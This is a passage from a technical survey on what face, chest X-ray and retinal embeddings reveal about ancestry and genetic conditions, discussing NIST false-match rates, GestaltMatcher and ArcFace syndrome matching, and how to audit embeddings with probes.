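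The team also distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. "Broad homogeneity" means that pairs from the same group score higher than pairs from different groups. "Specific homogeneity" means that pairs within one group produce more false matches than pairs within another. Only broad homogeneity directly shows that an embedding carries information about background, since an algorithm could have identical error rates within every group and still place each group in its own region of the embedding space.

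### One false match, worked through

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms on very large sets of official photographs. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST talk, includes one 2023 algorithm's false match rates by country of birth. The men compared were all between 20 and 35, and the threshold was the same for everyone.

Suppose an operator searches for a man in a gallery of N photographs that does not include him. If each comparison has a false match rate FMR, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

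1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The last two columns apply Grother's rates to a million single comparisons and to a search of 1,000 photographs.

| Where the two men were born | False match rate | False matches per million comparisons | Chance of a false match in a gallery of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 42 | 4% |
| Both in Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 645 | 48% |
| One in Poland, one in Ghana | 1 in a million or lower | 1 or fewer | 0.1% or lower |

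A Ghanaian-born man therefore has about an even chance of matching someone in a gallery of 1,000 young men from Ghana, and almost no chance of matching anyone in a gallery of 1,000 from Poland. The gap between the first two rows is specific homogeneity, and the gap between those rows and the third is broad homogeneity. An operator would normally set a stricter threshold for searches, which would lower all three figures. Grother also notes that some search algorithms do not behave as the formula assumes.

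The typical scores behind these rates may differ only modestly, since false matches come from the extreme upper end of the distribution. If the scores in each row were normally distributed with the same spread, the average for two Ghanaian-born men would be only about 0.7 standard deviations above the average for two Polish-born men. A pair of men born in the same country would then outscore a mixed pair at least 72% of the time for Poland and 86% for Ghana. That would be a fairly strong zero-shot signal of background, but these estimates extrapolate from very rare scores to ordinary ones and could be quite inaccurate.

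Sex and age also affect the false match rate. For Nigerian-born women over 65, the same algorithm at the same threshold had a rate of about 1 in 72.

### Why the rates differ between groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that summarises these tests, says that false matches arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even in pristine photographs. It also says that scores can shift for a group that is under-represented in the training data. NIST reported in 2019 that groups differed much more in false matches than in misses for many, but not all, of the algorithms it tested.

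Training data probably has a large influence on false match rates. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which would be surprising if anatomy alone determined the rates. An encoder trained to separate many thousands of Chinese people has presumably learned the features that distinguish them. In an encoder trained mostly on Europeans, much of the distance between a Chinese face and the other training faces may come from features that most Chinese people share.

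Models without specialised identity training show a different pattern from embedding systems, in which darker-skinned groups usually fare worst. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked language models that accept images to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. On one benchmark, for which they had assigned the ethnicity labels themselves, Caucasian faces had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight usable models. The comparison with embedding systems is loose, because the language models were much less accurate than dedicated systems and an equal error rate counts misses as well as false matches.

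Synthetic faces offer another test, since an experimenter can specify each face's ancestry in the prompt to an image generator. According to *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), the groups ranked in much the same order of similarity for synthetic faces as for real ones, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. But the generators have their own biases. One made West African faces so alike that the researchers discarded 70% as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of Northern European faces. A second generator produced smaller differences between groups, and its ranking agreed less well with the ranking for real faces. Synthetic faces therefore cannot yet show how much of the effect comes from the encoder.

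An encoder can give high scores to pairs of strangers within a group and still be good at telling members of that group apart. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared the gap between average same-person and different-person scores, measured in standard deviations. For one network, the gap was 6.69 for African-American images and 6.59 for Caucasian images. A group's scores can all be shifted upwards, which produces more false matches and fewer misses at a shared threshold. But this measure gives little information about the extreme scores that cause false matches, so a separate threshold for each group might not fully equalise the errors.

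Same-person scores may depend more on the photograph than on the person's race label. Sirotin (2021) described tests of one matching algorithm with 11 camera systems, in which the lightness of the face predicted the score better than race did, and the size of the effect varied by camera system. A study that recorded only race would have attributed the difference to race, even though it depended largely on how each camera handled dark and light skin.

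### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists have no established way to tell race from an X-ray, which does not show skin colour. The networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for chest X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

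The team then tried to find where the information was. They tested the networks on images blurred to remove fine detail and on images filtered to leave only edges and texture. The networks could still predict race after either kind of filtering, including from images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not recognise them as X-rays. Cropping or masking parts of the images did not isolate one region that held the information.

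They also tested whether known differences between patients could explain the result. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses and breast density each reached 0.61. Dimming the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density had little effect. None of these factors alone can fully explain the result, and although weak cues can add up to a stronger one, these are unlikely to reach 0.99 together.

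These networks were trained to predict race, so the experiment shows that the images contain the signal, but not that a network trained for something else would keep it. To test that, researchers have to probe models trained to detect disease.

### Models trained for disease

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race. The new layer predicted race better than chance, but they argue that this is not enough to show that the network uses race in its diagnoses. They also examined whether the directions that separated patients by race were the ones that separated sick patients from healthy ones. Finally, they compared error rates after resampling the test set so that each group had similar ages and rates of disease, which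 removed part of the difference in error rates between groups.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed many disease models in the same way. Models whose features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlation supports this, but a model that picks up more of everything in the image, including differences between hospitals, might show both effects.

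A probe on a disease model also needs a baseline from before the disease training. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Popular Pre-Trained Convolutional Neural Networks Implicitly Learn* (Roberts, 2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet, whose labels name everyday objects. The networks accurately predicted race labels in a large set of face photographs, even with few labelled examples. Some of them were trained further on those labels, so only the results from frozen features are evidence of what the networks already contained. If a network trained to recognise objects can reveal race from faces, a chest X-ray network that began with the same ImageNet training may reveal race for the same reason. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers, which revealed race even after training on faces of a single race, also suggest that networks can encode race without being trained to distinguish it.

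As with the retinal encoder, probing the network before and after training would settle this. An increase in probe accuracy would suggest that race, or something correlated with it, helped the network predict the disease labels.

### Camera settings and pigment

Part of the signal of race in X-rays comes from how technicians take and process the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, simulated changes to an image's contrast and field of view and found that they shifted a network's predictions of race. The angle of the X-ray also mattered, and the mix of angles differed between racial groups in the original hospital data. For example, technicians use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, so a group that arrives at hospital sicker will have more images from these machines. Adjusting for these technical differences,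 without using any information about race, reduced disease models' known tendency to miss illness in some groups.

Lotter's experiments show that acquisition settings influence the prediction, but not that they fully explain it. A network that relied only on one hospital's imaging practices should fail at another hospital. The networks of Gichoya and colleagues did not fail at other hospitals, although hospitals in the same country may share many of these practices.

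Pigment is the leading candidate for the signal of ancestry in retinal images. Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging shows ethnicity is not biology*, devised a continuous score for how pigmented the back of the eye looks in a photograph. In UK Biobank, they found 20 regions of the genome associated with the score, all previously linked to skin, hair or eye colour. Average scores differed strongly between self-reported ethnic groups, but the groups overlapped considerably. The title's claim rests on this overlap. A person's ethnic group does not determine how pigmented their retina is, so researchers who want to describe biological variation should measure it directly.

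Vargas Quiros and colleagues cite this work to support their suggestion that their encoder uses pigment as a stable cue to identity. If it does, their probe's ethnicity score may mostly reflect a single physical trait.

Networks may use cues besides pigment. *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence With Risk of Racial Bias in Retinal Images* (Coyner et al., 2023) describes networks trained to tell whether retinal images came from Black or White infants, using the race that parents had reported. The networks were almost always right. They were nearly as accurate when given only colourless maps of the blood vessels, and still succeeded after the researchers gave every vessel the same brightness and width. The shape of the vessels may differ between groups, or the software that drew the maps may have missed more of the thin vessels against a darker background, which would leave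 a trace of pigment in the maps.

### Ancestry or its correlates

A high ethnicity score in these experiments could mean that the embedding reflects ancestry, since many inherited features of a face, chest or eye vary with it. The score could also come from something that correlates with ancestry only in a particular dataset, such as the camera, the clinic or the mix of ages. For instance, if most of the non-European participants in a cohort are in their fifties and most of the Europeans are in their seventies, a probe can predict ethnicity well by detecting age.

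Pigment is inherited, so a probe that detects it detects something about ancestry. But a fairly small number of genes strongly influence pigment, and populations with little recent ancestry in common can have similar pigmentation. Embeddings would distinguish such populations if they encoded many inherited features, but not if they encoded only pigment. The difference matters for privacy because a skin-tone cue reveals little that an ordinary photograph does not, while patients might not expect an X-ray or retinal scan to reveal their ancestry in detail.

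Separating these possibilities requires images taken under one protocol from people with genetic data. UK Biobank comes close for the retina. It has genetic data, and Vargas Quiros and colleagues report that 68,514 of its participants had their retinas photographed at six centres in 2009 and 2010, all with the same model of camera. Even if only one in twenty of them had recent ancestry outside Europe, that would be more than 3,400 people, whereas the Rotterdam result came from about 40 eyes.

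With such data, a researcher could replace the ethnic categories with a continuous measure of genetic ancestry and see how much of its variance a model explains in people it was not trained on. The first model would use only the known correlates, namely pigment score, age, sex and centre. The second would add the embedding. The quantity of interest is the gain:

ΔR² = R²(correlates + embedding) − R²(correlates)

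If the correlates explained 50% of the variance and adding the embedding raised this to 51%, the embedding would contain almost nothing about ancestry beyond those correlates. A rise to 75% would mean the embedding reflected other inherited features or an unrecorded correlate.

Comparing siblings of mixed ancestry could help to exclude unrecorded correlates. A brother and sister with two grandparents from West Africa and two from Europe may inherit noticeably different proportions of DNA from each side, even though they grew up in one household and probably attended the same clinics. If the sibling with more West African DNA also had the embedding closer to the West African average, after adjustment for pigment, age and sex, the camera and the clinic would be unlikely explanations. The same design would work for faces if the photographer used fixed lighting and measured skin colour with an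 instrument instead of estimating it from the picture.

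## Medical conditions in face embeddings

Ancestry influences the face through many genes, most with small effects. A change in a single gene, or an extra chromosome, can alter the face enough for a doctor to suspect the cause on sight, as with Down syndrome. Clinical geneticists have built software that suggests diagnoses using the facial resemblance between patients with the same disorder. When testing it, they also measured how well a network trained only to tell healthy people apart from one another can match patients who share a disorder.

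### How a disorder changes the face

Much of the face forms from neural crest cells, which migrate into the head of the embryo from the edge of the developing nervous system. A gene that guides this process often also acts in the brain or other organs, so one mutation can cause both intellectual disability and an unusual face. In Schuurs-Hoeijmakers syndrome, for example, a mutation in the gene PACS1 disrupts the migration of these cells, and unrelated patients look strikingly alike.

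Only some genetic diseases have this effect. Mahdi, Caldeira and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A 3D Clinical Face Phenotype Space of Genetic Syndromes* that 30% to 40% of patients with genetic diseases have changes to the head or face. They add that severity varies between patients, and that age, ethnicity and family resemblance make the signs harder to recognize.

A genetic disorder is as permanent as ancestry, so its traces can survive identity training under both the discard view and the overlearning view. An encoder that uses the spacing of the eyes or the width of the nasal bridge to tell healthy people apart may place two patients with the same unusual spacing close together. How well an identity encoder matches patients shows how much detail it keeps about permanent features.

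### Matching a patient to diagnosed patients

GestaltMatcher, which researchers at the University of Bonn and the diagnostic software company FDNA described in 2022, searches for similar patients. FDNA's earlier system, DeepGestalt, is a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of syndromes and needs photographs of at least seven patients to learn each one. More than half of known disease genes have fewer than ten reports in ClinVar, a public database of mutations, so most syndromes are too rare for that approach.

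GestaltMatcher keeps DeepGestalt's encoder and discards the classifier, much as ArcFace's developers do after identity training. The encoder turns a portrait into 320 numbers. The system then computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the portrait to every photograph in a gallery of diagnosed patients, and ranks each syndrome by the distance to its closest photograph.

Suppose the photographs closest to a new patient's show two patients with Noonan syndrome at distances of 0.30 and 0.32, one with Kabuki syndrome at 0.35 and one with Cornelia de Lange syndrome at 0.41. The ranking is Noonan, Kabuki, Cornelia de Lange. If the new patient has Kabuki syndrome, the result counts as correct for top-10 accuracy but not for top-1 accuracy. Adding a new syndrome requires only one photograph of a diagnosed patient and no training.

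### The same network with and without patients

The developers had 26,152 photographs of 17,560 patients with 1,115 syndromes, of which they classed 299 as frequent and 816 as rare. They first trained the network to recognise people in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of web photographs of 10,575 people assumed to be healthy. They then made a second version by fine-tuning the first on patients with the frequent syndromes. Neither version was trained on the rare ones.

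| Test | Encoder | Top-1 | Multiple of chance | Top-10 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 frequent syndromes | Healthy faces only | 10.69% | 32 | 31.46% | 9 |
| 299 frequent syndromes | Fine-tuned on patients | 21.06% | 63 | 49.12% | 15 |
| 816 rare syndromes | Healthy faces only | 9.46% | 77 | 21.77% | 18 |
| 816 rare syndromes | Fine-tuned on patients | 13.66% | 111 | 29.56% | 24 |

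Random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.33% on the frequent syndromes and 0.12% on the rare ones. Top-10 accuracy would be ten times as high. These baselines are fair even though some syndromes have far more photographs than others, because the developers averaged accuracy over syndromes. A system that always named the most common syndrome would be right for only one of the 299 frequent syndromes, so it would also score 0.33%.

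The table contains two kinds of untrained capability, and the second row is an example of neither. In the healthy-only rows, the encoder was not trained on any disorder, so its success comes from identity training alone. In the last row, an encoder trained to tell 299 syndromes apart can also match patients with syndromes outside that list. This is useful to doctors, but it is generalisation from medical labels, so it doesn't show what an ordinary face recognition system can do.

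The developers concluded that it is important to train the encoder on patients as well as healthy faces. Their figures support this for building a diagnostic tool, since fine-tuning nearly doubled top-1 accuracy on the frequent syndromes. But the encoder trained only on healthy faces already reached half of the fine-tuned version's top-1 accuracy on those syndromes and 69% of it on the rare ones, which matters more to someone worried about what a face embedding reveals.

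An encoder can beat chance 77-fold and still get more than nine out of ten first matches wrong, because chance is so low with hundreds of candidates. Accuracy on the rare syndromes also depends heavily on what else is in the gallery. When the developers searched all 1,115 syndromes together, the healthy-only encoder's top-1 accuracy fell from 9.46% to 4.02% on rare syndromes, but only from 10.69% to 9.70% on frequent ones. A patient with a rare syndrome has about three photographs to match, while the combined gallery also holds some 20,000 photographs of people with frequent syndromes, any of whom may happen to look more similar.

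However, nearest-neighbour distance may understate what the embeddings contain. When the developers used the fine-tuned network's classifier instead of nearest neighbours, top-1 accuracy on the frequent syndromes rose from 21.06% to 35.94%. A probe trained on the frozen healthy-only embeddings might bring a similar gain, but the developers did not report results for one.

### Age, ancestry, relatives and photo source

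Two patients with the same syndrome may also be the same age, come from the same region or appear in the same medical article. An encoder could match them because of any of these similarities without responding to the syndrome.

There is a limit to how much a coarse cue can contribute. Suppose a cue sorts patients into G groups, and a system guesses the syndrome from the group alone. It has only one best guess for each group, so it can name at most G different syndromes. Its accuracy averaged over C syndromes therefore satisfies

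accuracy ≤ G / C

To reach 10.69% on the 299 frequent syndromes, the cue must divide patients into at least 32 groups, and to reach 9.46% on the 816 rare ones, it must divide them into at least 78. Two sexes, six age bands and six ancestry groups make 72 combinations, which is too few for the rare syndromes. For the frequent ones, 72 would be enough only if each combination contained, on average, about 44% of all patients with the syndrome guessed for it. Most genetic syndromes affect both sexes and persist for life, so age, sex and broad ancestry are unlikely to explain the healthy-only result by themselves, though they could contribute to it.

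The limit doesn't help with cues that have thousands of possible values, such as a person's family or the source of the photograph. The developers divided their data by patient rather than by family, so an affected boy could be in the test set and his affected sister in the gallery. They found that affected relatives were much closer together than unrelated people and attribute this to features that have nothing to do with the disorder. With about three gallery photographs per rare syndrome, one sibling is enough to produce a correct match. This might partly explain why the healthy-only encoder did almost as well on rare syndromes as on frequent ones, which had about 67 gallery photographs each.

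In a smaller experiment, the developers tested 91 patients from 79 families, described in 15 articles on newly discovered disorders. For each patient, they searched a gallery of about 3,500 photographs and counted a match as correct only if it showed someone from a different family with a mutation in the same gene. The healthy-only encoder placed a correct match among the 30 nearest photographs for 40 of the 91 patients, and the fine-tuned encoder did so for 48. A random ranking would do so for about six.

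Family likeness cannot explain those 40 matches. The photographs for each disorder came from a single article, so the journal's processing could have given them a similar sharpness or colour. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should then have produced matches for every disorder, and the fine-tuned encoder matched none of the patients with mutations in the genes CCDC47, CHD4 or ZNF148. It matched all four patients with mutations in DDX6 and all ten with mutations in TMEM94, whose families had been recruited in India, Qatar, the United States and Switzerland.

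Expert ratings support this. Three specialists in recognising genetic syndromes rated how characteristic each syndrome's face is. The developers then trained an encoder without 50 of the syndromes and tested it on those 50. Its accuracy was higher for syndromes with more characteristic faces (rank correlation 0.40) and was not significantly related to how common the syndromes are. They also reported that patients with ten common syndromes formed clear clusters, while patients with ten syndromes that do not affect the face formed none. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the encoder had been trained on the first ten syndromes but not on the others.

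All of this supporting evidence comes from encoders trained on patients. Repeating the same checks with the healthy-only version would need no new photographs.

### Stronger face recognition needs patients less

The healthy-only encoder of 2022 used a design from 2014 and was a weak face recogniser by current standards. Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Deep Facial Phenotyping for Ultra-rare Disorder Verification Using Model Ensembles*, replaced it with publicly available ArcFace encoders. They tested these on the GestaltMatcher Database, which researchers can apply to use. It then held 7,459 photographs of patients with 204 frequent and 245 rare disorders. Chance accuracy is 0.49% for the frequent disorders and 0.41% for the rare ones. The table gives top-1 accuracy before and after fine-tuning on patients with the frequent disorders.

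| Identity training set | People in it | Frequent, before | Frequent, after | Rare, before | Rare, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 15.52% | 27.50% | 20.31% | 17.56% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 21.84% | 35.37% | 22.74% | 19.29% |
| MS1MV2 | 85,000 | 29.14% | 39.98% | 29.04% | 21.86% |
| MS1MV3 | 93,000 | 31.54% | 45.06% | 29.52% | 24.31% |
| Glint360K | 360,000 | 32.43% | 41.58% | 33.00% | 26.55% |

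For all five encoders, fine-tuning improved results on the disorders it covered and worsened them on the others. This reverses the 2022 finding for unseen syndromes. The reversal comes from the encoder, not the new test data, because the older network still gained from fine-tuning on this database, rising from 14.64% to 19.26% on rare disorders. Even the ArcFace encoder trained on the same CASIA photographs as the older network did better before any training on patient photographs (22.74%) than the older network did after it.

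Hustinx and colleagues think that the encoders overfitted to the small set of patients and lost general facial features. Ordinary face recognition also got worse. The Glint360K encoder's accuracy at deciding whether two photographs show the same person fell from 99.0% to 84.9%. The features that distinguish healthy people therefore seem to be largely the same ones that group patients with an unfamiliar disorder.

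Training on more people also improved disorder matching, with diminishing returns. An encoder that separates 360,000 people has to respond to finer differences in facial structure than one that separates 10,000. The number of photographs seems to matter less. VGGFace2 has nearly seven times as many photographs as CASIA-WebFace but gave worse results, perhaps because its roughly 360 photographs per person trained the encoder to ignore more kinds of variation. This explanation is only a guess, since the datasets also differ in other ways.

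The best system combined three encoders, two fine-tuned on patients and one trained only on identity. It averaged their distances over four versions of each photograph (original and mirrored, each in colour and in grey). Its top-1 accuracy was 52.99% on frequent disorders and 35.98% on rare ones. The identity-only encoder alone scored 33.47% on the rare disorders, so adding the two patient-trained encoders gained only 2.5 points, some of which may come from averaging.

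An off-the-shelf face recognition encoder thus ranks the correct disorder first for about a third of patients with rare disorders, 81 times the rate expected by chance. Many of the photographs come from published case reports, so photographs of relatives or from the same article could inflate this figure, as they could the 2022 one.

### What happens with unaffected people

In every test so far, the person in the photograph was assumed to have a genetic disorder, and the task was to identify which one. The method always finds a nearest neighbour, so it will return a diagnosis for anybody, even someone without a genetic disorder.

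*Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* (Reiter, Pantel et al., 2024) used the score of each person's best match to separate patients from 323 unaffected people, who matched one group of patients in age, sex and ethnicity. GestaltMatcher's AUC was 0.55, barely above chance, and DeepGestalt's was 0.73. GestaltMatcher's median best score was 0.427 for the patients in the matched group and 0.42 for the unaffected people.

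GestaltMatcher was much better at naming the disorder in people who had one. Averaged over syndromes, it ranked the right one first for 43% of patients and in the top 30 for 76%. But it put Angelman syndrome, which has rather mild facial signs, in the top 30 for 84% of the unaffected people. Reiter and colleagues conclude that GestaltMatcher cannot currently be used to screen for people with these disorders.

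The embedding may still contain the information despite the low AUC. The distance to the nearest patient depends on how crowded that part of the space is, so an average-looking person may have many patients nearby, while a patient with a very unusual face may be far from everyone. A classifier trained on both patients and unaffected people can learn to correct for this. FDNA trained D-Score to separate these two groups using the output of a syndrome classification network, and it reached an AUC of 0.86. However, its scores for unaffected people rose with age, probably because most of its training photographs showed children.

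Facial shape alone can also indicate a syndrome. Mahdi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on 3D scans in which a model correctly classified 87% of unaffected people and 72% of people with a syndrome. They trained their own encoder on such scans, using a triplet loss with syndromes as the labels, and report that it generalises to syndromes outside its training set. Scans of the face's surface have no lighting or image compression, so these results cannot come from the photographic cues that undermined the kinship datasets. However, these models were trained on patients. Hustinx and colleagues tested their identity-only encoders on patients alone, so their results don't show whether such an encoder can distinguish people with a disorder from people without one.

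### How ancestry affects the matches

Doctors can mistake a feature that is common in one population for a sign of disease in another. Upward-slanting eyes are a sign of Down syndrome among Europeans but common among healthy people in Asia. An embedding that reflects ancestry could produce similar errors.

Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024), in *GestaltMatcher Database*, examined this with an enlarged version of the database, containing 10,980 photographs of 8,346 patients. Of those with known ancestry, 67% were European, 19% Asian and 7% African. The patient-trained system's top-1 accuracy was 62% for African patients and 55% for Europeans, but the European patients had a much wider range of disorders, including very rare ones that are harder to match. On the six disorders that both groups had, accuracy was 81% for Europeans and 64% for Africans. Those figures come from 32 European and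 14 African photographs, so two or three more correct matches among the Africans would have closed most of the gap. On 36 disorders shared by Europeans and Asians, accuracy was 65% for Europeans and 58% for Asians.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. Lesmann and colleagues started with about 3,100 photographs of European patients and added about 1,600 more, either all European or all non-European. Top-1 accuracy, averaged over ancestry groups, was 66.9% with the added non-European photographs and 49.7% with the added European ones. Accuracy rose from 29% to 54% for patients of sub-Saharan ancestry and fell by about four percentage points for European patients.

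In a further experiment, adding only gallery photographs of non-European patients, with the encoder unchanged, clearly raised accuracy for non-European patients and left it the same for Europeans. If distance in the embedding depended only on the disorder, a Nigerian child with Noonan syndrome would match European children with the syndrome as well as African ones. Since the ancestry of the gallery matters, the distance must reflect both disorder and ancestry. Ancestry can therefore hide a disorder when the gallery lacks patients of similar ancestry, and can produce a correct match for the wrong reason when most patients with a rare disorder come from one population.

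These experiments used encoders fine-tuned on patients. The effect may well be larger in identity-only encoders, where strangers of similar background already score higher. Measuring it would require running the gallery experiment on an identity-only encoder.

### One gene with two disorders

A 2026 discovery allows a more controlled test of whether patients match because of a disorder. Mutations in one copy of the gene RNU4-2 cause ReNU syndrome, a fairly common developmental disorder. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* (Rius, Blakes et al., 2026) described a second, recessive disorder in people with mutations in both copies, in different parts of the gene from those in ReNU syndrome. The two disorders share many symptoms, including developmental delay and seizures, so it was unclear whether they were distinct.

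The researchers used GestaltMatcher to compare photographs of 90 people with ReNU syndrome, 11 with the recessive disorder and 100 who each had a different disorder. The system had been trained on 274 disorders, with ReNU patients deliberately left out. The researchers computed the distance between the embeddings for every pair of people except siblings, then compared the groups with a statistical model that allows for each person appearing in many pairs.

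Pairs of people with ReNU syndrome had closer face embeddings than pairs from the mixed group, and so did pairs with the recessive disorder. Pairs made up of one person with each disorder were no closer than the mixed pairs (P = 0.37). Rius and colleagues infer that each disorder has its own facial pattern. The two disorders also differed in brain scans and gene activity.

Removing siblings makes this test better controlled than most earlier ones. But 11 people form at most 55 pairs, and the comparison did not adjust for age or ancestry. If several of the 11 came from the same population, shared ancestry alone would make their embeddings closer than those of people in a mixed group. The very small P values for the two disorders also do not measure the size of the effect. A group's embeddings can be reliably closer on average even if a single photograph poorly predicts whether someone belongs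 to the group. Because the encoder was trained on other patients, the result belongs with the unseen syndromes of 2022, not with the healthy-only rows.

### PhenoScore and FaceAge

Two other well-known systems may be evidence that face embeddings contain medical information. The strength of that evidence depends on whether their developers kept the face encoder frozen or trained it for the task.

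Dingemans, Hinne and colleagues describe PhenoScore in *PhenoScore quantifies phenotypic variation for rare genetic diseases by combining facial analysis* (2023). It combines features from face recognition technology with a patient's other symptoms, coded in a standard medical vocabulary, and then tests whether two groups of patients differ. *SETBP1 variants outside the degron disrupt DNA-binding, transcription and neuronal differentiation capacity* (2025), a study of a gene linked to two disorders, describes training PhenoScore on five patients with each disorder and then scoring new patients between 0 and 1.

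Ten photographs are far too few to retrain a deep network, so the face encoder almost certainly stays frozen and only the small classifier on top learns from patients. That makes PhenoScore a probe in the sense used here, and closer to the healthy-only rows than GestaltMatcher's fine-tuned encoder is. The classifier also uses symptoms, so its overall accuracy doesn't measure what can be predicted from the face, which would require a score based on the face features alone.

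FaceAge, published in 2025, estimates how old a person looks as a sign of their health. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a 2026 review, describes it as a convolutional network trained on 58,851 healthy people and tested on 4,906 patients with cancer. Its developers therefore trained it with age as the label rather than reading age from a frozen identity encoder. Even if they started from a face recognition network, the result shows what a network can learn from faces, not what information identity training leaves in an embedding.

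FaceAge does not diagnose cancer either. According to *Skin aging*, another 2026 review, it overestimated the age of patients with cancer by 4.79 years on average. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, which applied it to the identification photographs of people with lung cancer, gives its average error for people aged 60 and over as 4.09 years. An average gap of 4.79 years is clear across thousands of patients, but many healthy people would show the same gap through error alone. The finding that the gap helps to predict survival among patients is less likely to be affected by differences between hospital photographs and other photographs, because everyone compared is a patient.

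Using photographs from different sources for patients and controls is a serious problem when researchers try to detect cancer. In *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared photographs of patients with photographs of other people from MegaAge, a public dataset. They matched the two groups by age and sex and removed the backgrounds, but a network could still separate the groups by camera, lighting or image compression without detecting any effect of the disease.

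Cancer would be a harder test of the discard view than a genetic syndrome, because a person has it in only some of their photographs. If a probe on a frozen identity encoder could distinguish photographs taken before the illness from those taken during it, after controlling for age and camera, that would be good evidence that encoders keep information they do not need.

### What would show that a deployed system reveals a diagnosis

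The identity-only results make it plausible that an ordinary face recognition system stores medical information, because Hustinx and colleagues tested ArcFace encoders close to those such systems use. However, the people in their tests are much less representative of the people such systems record, nearly all of whom have no genetic syndrome.

A convincing test would freeze a deployed encoder and apply it to patients and unaffected people photographed with the same equipment. The unaffected people should include the patients' own brothers and sisters. For each pair of siblings, let s(a, P) be the average cosine similarity between the affected sibling and a group P of unrelated patients with the same disorder, and s(u, P) the same average for the unaffected sibling. The quantity to measure is

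D = s(a, P) − s(u, P)

If the patients match only because of ancestry or how the photographs were taken, D should average about zero, because siblings share both. If the embedding reflects the disorder, D should be positive. For example, if the affected sibling averages 0.25 and the unaffected one 0.15, the difference of 0.10 cannot come from family background, though the researchers would still have to allow for differences in age and sex. None of the photographs in P should come from the same article or clinic as the siblings.

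A positive average would show that the information is present, but identifying which individuals have a condition is much harder. For example, if a disorder affects one person in 10,000 and a system detects 80% of those who have it, at least half of the people it flags will have the disorder only if it flags no more than about one in 12,500 unaffected people. Estimating a rate that low takes tens of thousands of unaffected people, and the test by Reiter and colleagues had 323.

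The risk also depends on what an outsider can obtain. Someone with a stolen set of embeddings would need to compare them with embeddings of diagnosed patients from the same encoder, which anyone able to run that encoder could make from photographs in medical journals. Someone who sees only whether the system matches two faces as the same person would learn far less, since two unrelated patients with the same syndrome will presumably rarely score above a strict identity threshold.

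## How to test an embedding for a named attribute

If an auditor suspects that a face embedding reveals a particular attribute, such as sleep apnoea, they can train a probe on the face embeddings of people whose condition is known. The procedure is simple, but the result can be hard to interpret because both high and low scores have several possible causes.

### The basic procedure

1. Freeze the encoder and run every input through it once. For a model like ArcFace, this gives a table with one row per photograph and 512 columns.
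2. Label the inputs from a source other than the picture, such as a sleep study or a DNA test, not from annotators' impressions.
3. Divide the people into training, validation and test sets, with all photographs of one person in the same set. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising people it has already seen. A kinship test must keep whole families together for the same reason.
4. Fit the probe on the training set, and use the validation set to choose its settings and any threshold.
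5. Score the test set once. Report the AUC or balanced accuracy with a 95% interval, next to the score for always giving the more common answer.

The interval should reflect the number of people, since ten pictures of one man are not ten independent cases. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher draws people at random from the test set, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the AUC. The researcher repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of those AUCs form the interval.

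A formula gives the spread to expect from guessing. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use it to plan audits of language models. With n₊ people who have the attribute and n₋ who do not, the AUC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

σ₀ = √[ (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) ]

For 50 people of each kind this is 0.058, so a useless probe will usually score between 0.39 and 0.61.

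Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. The scores are then less reliable than the formula implies. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, the spread of scores was 17% to 31% wider than the formula predicts. The problem was much worse when they repeated the split with five random seeds and treated the results as independent experiments: 22% to 37% of tests found a signal, instead of the intended 5%.

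Testing many attributes also produces false discoveries. Terhörst and colleagues examined 113 attributes, of which five or six would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if the embeddings contained none of them. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of attributes tested.

### Attributes of one input and relations between two

For an attribute of one input, such as a diagnosis, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one embedding. Kinship is a relation between two inputs, and a weighted sum over both embeddings cannot detect it. Suppose the probe gives a mother a and a daughter a′ the score u·a + v·a′, and there is a second mother b with a daughter b′. The two related pairs have a total score of

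(u·a + v·a′) + (u·b + v·b′)

Swapping the daughters between two related pairs gives two unrelated pairs with the same total score. Related pairs therefore cannot score higher on average than unrelated ones, whatever the weights are.

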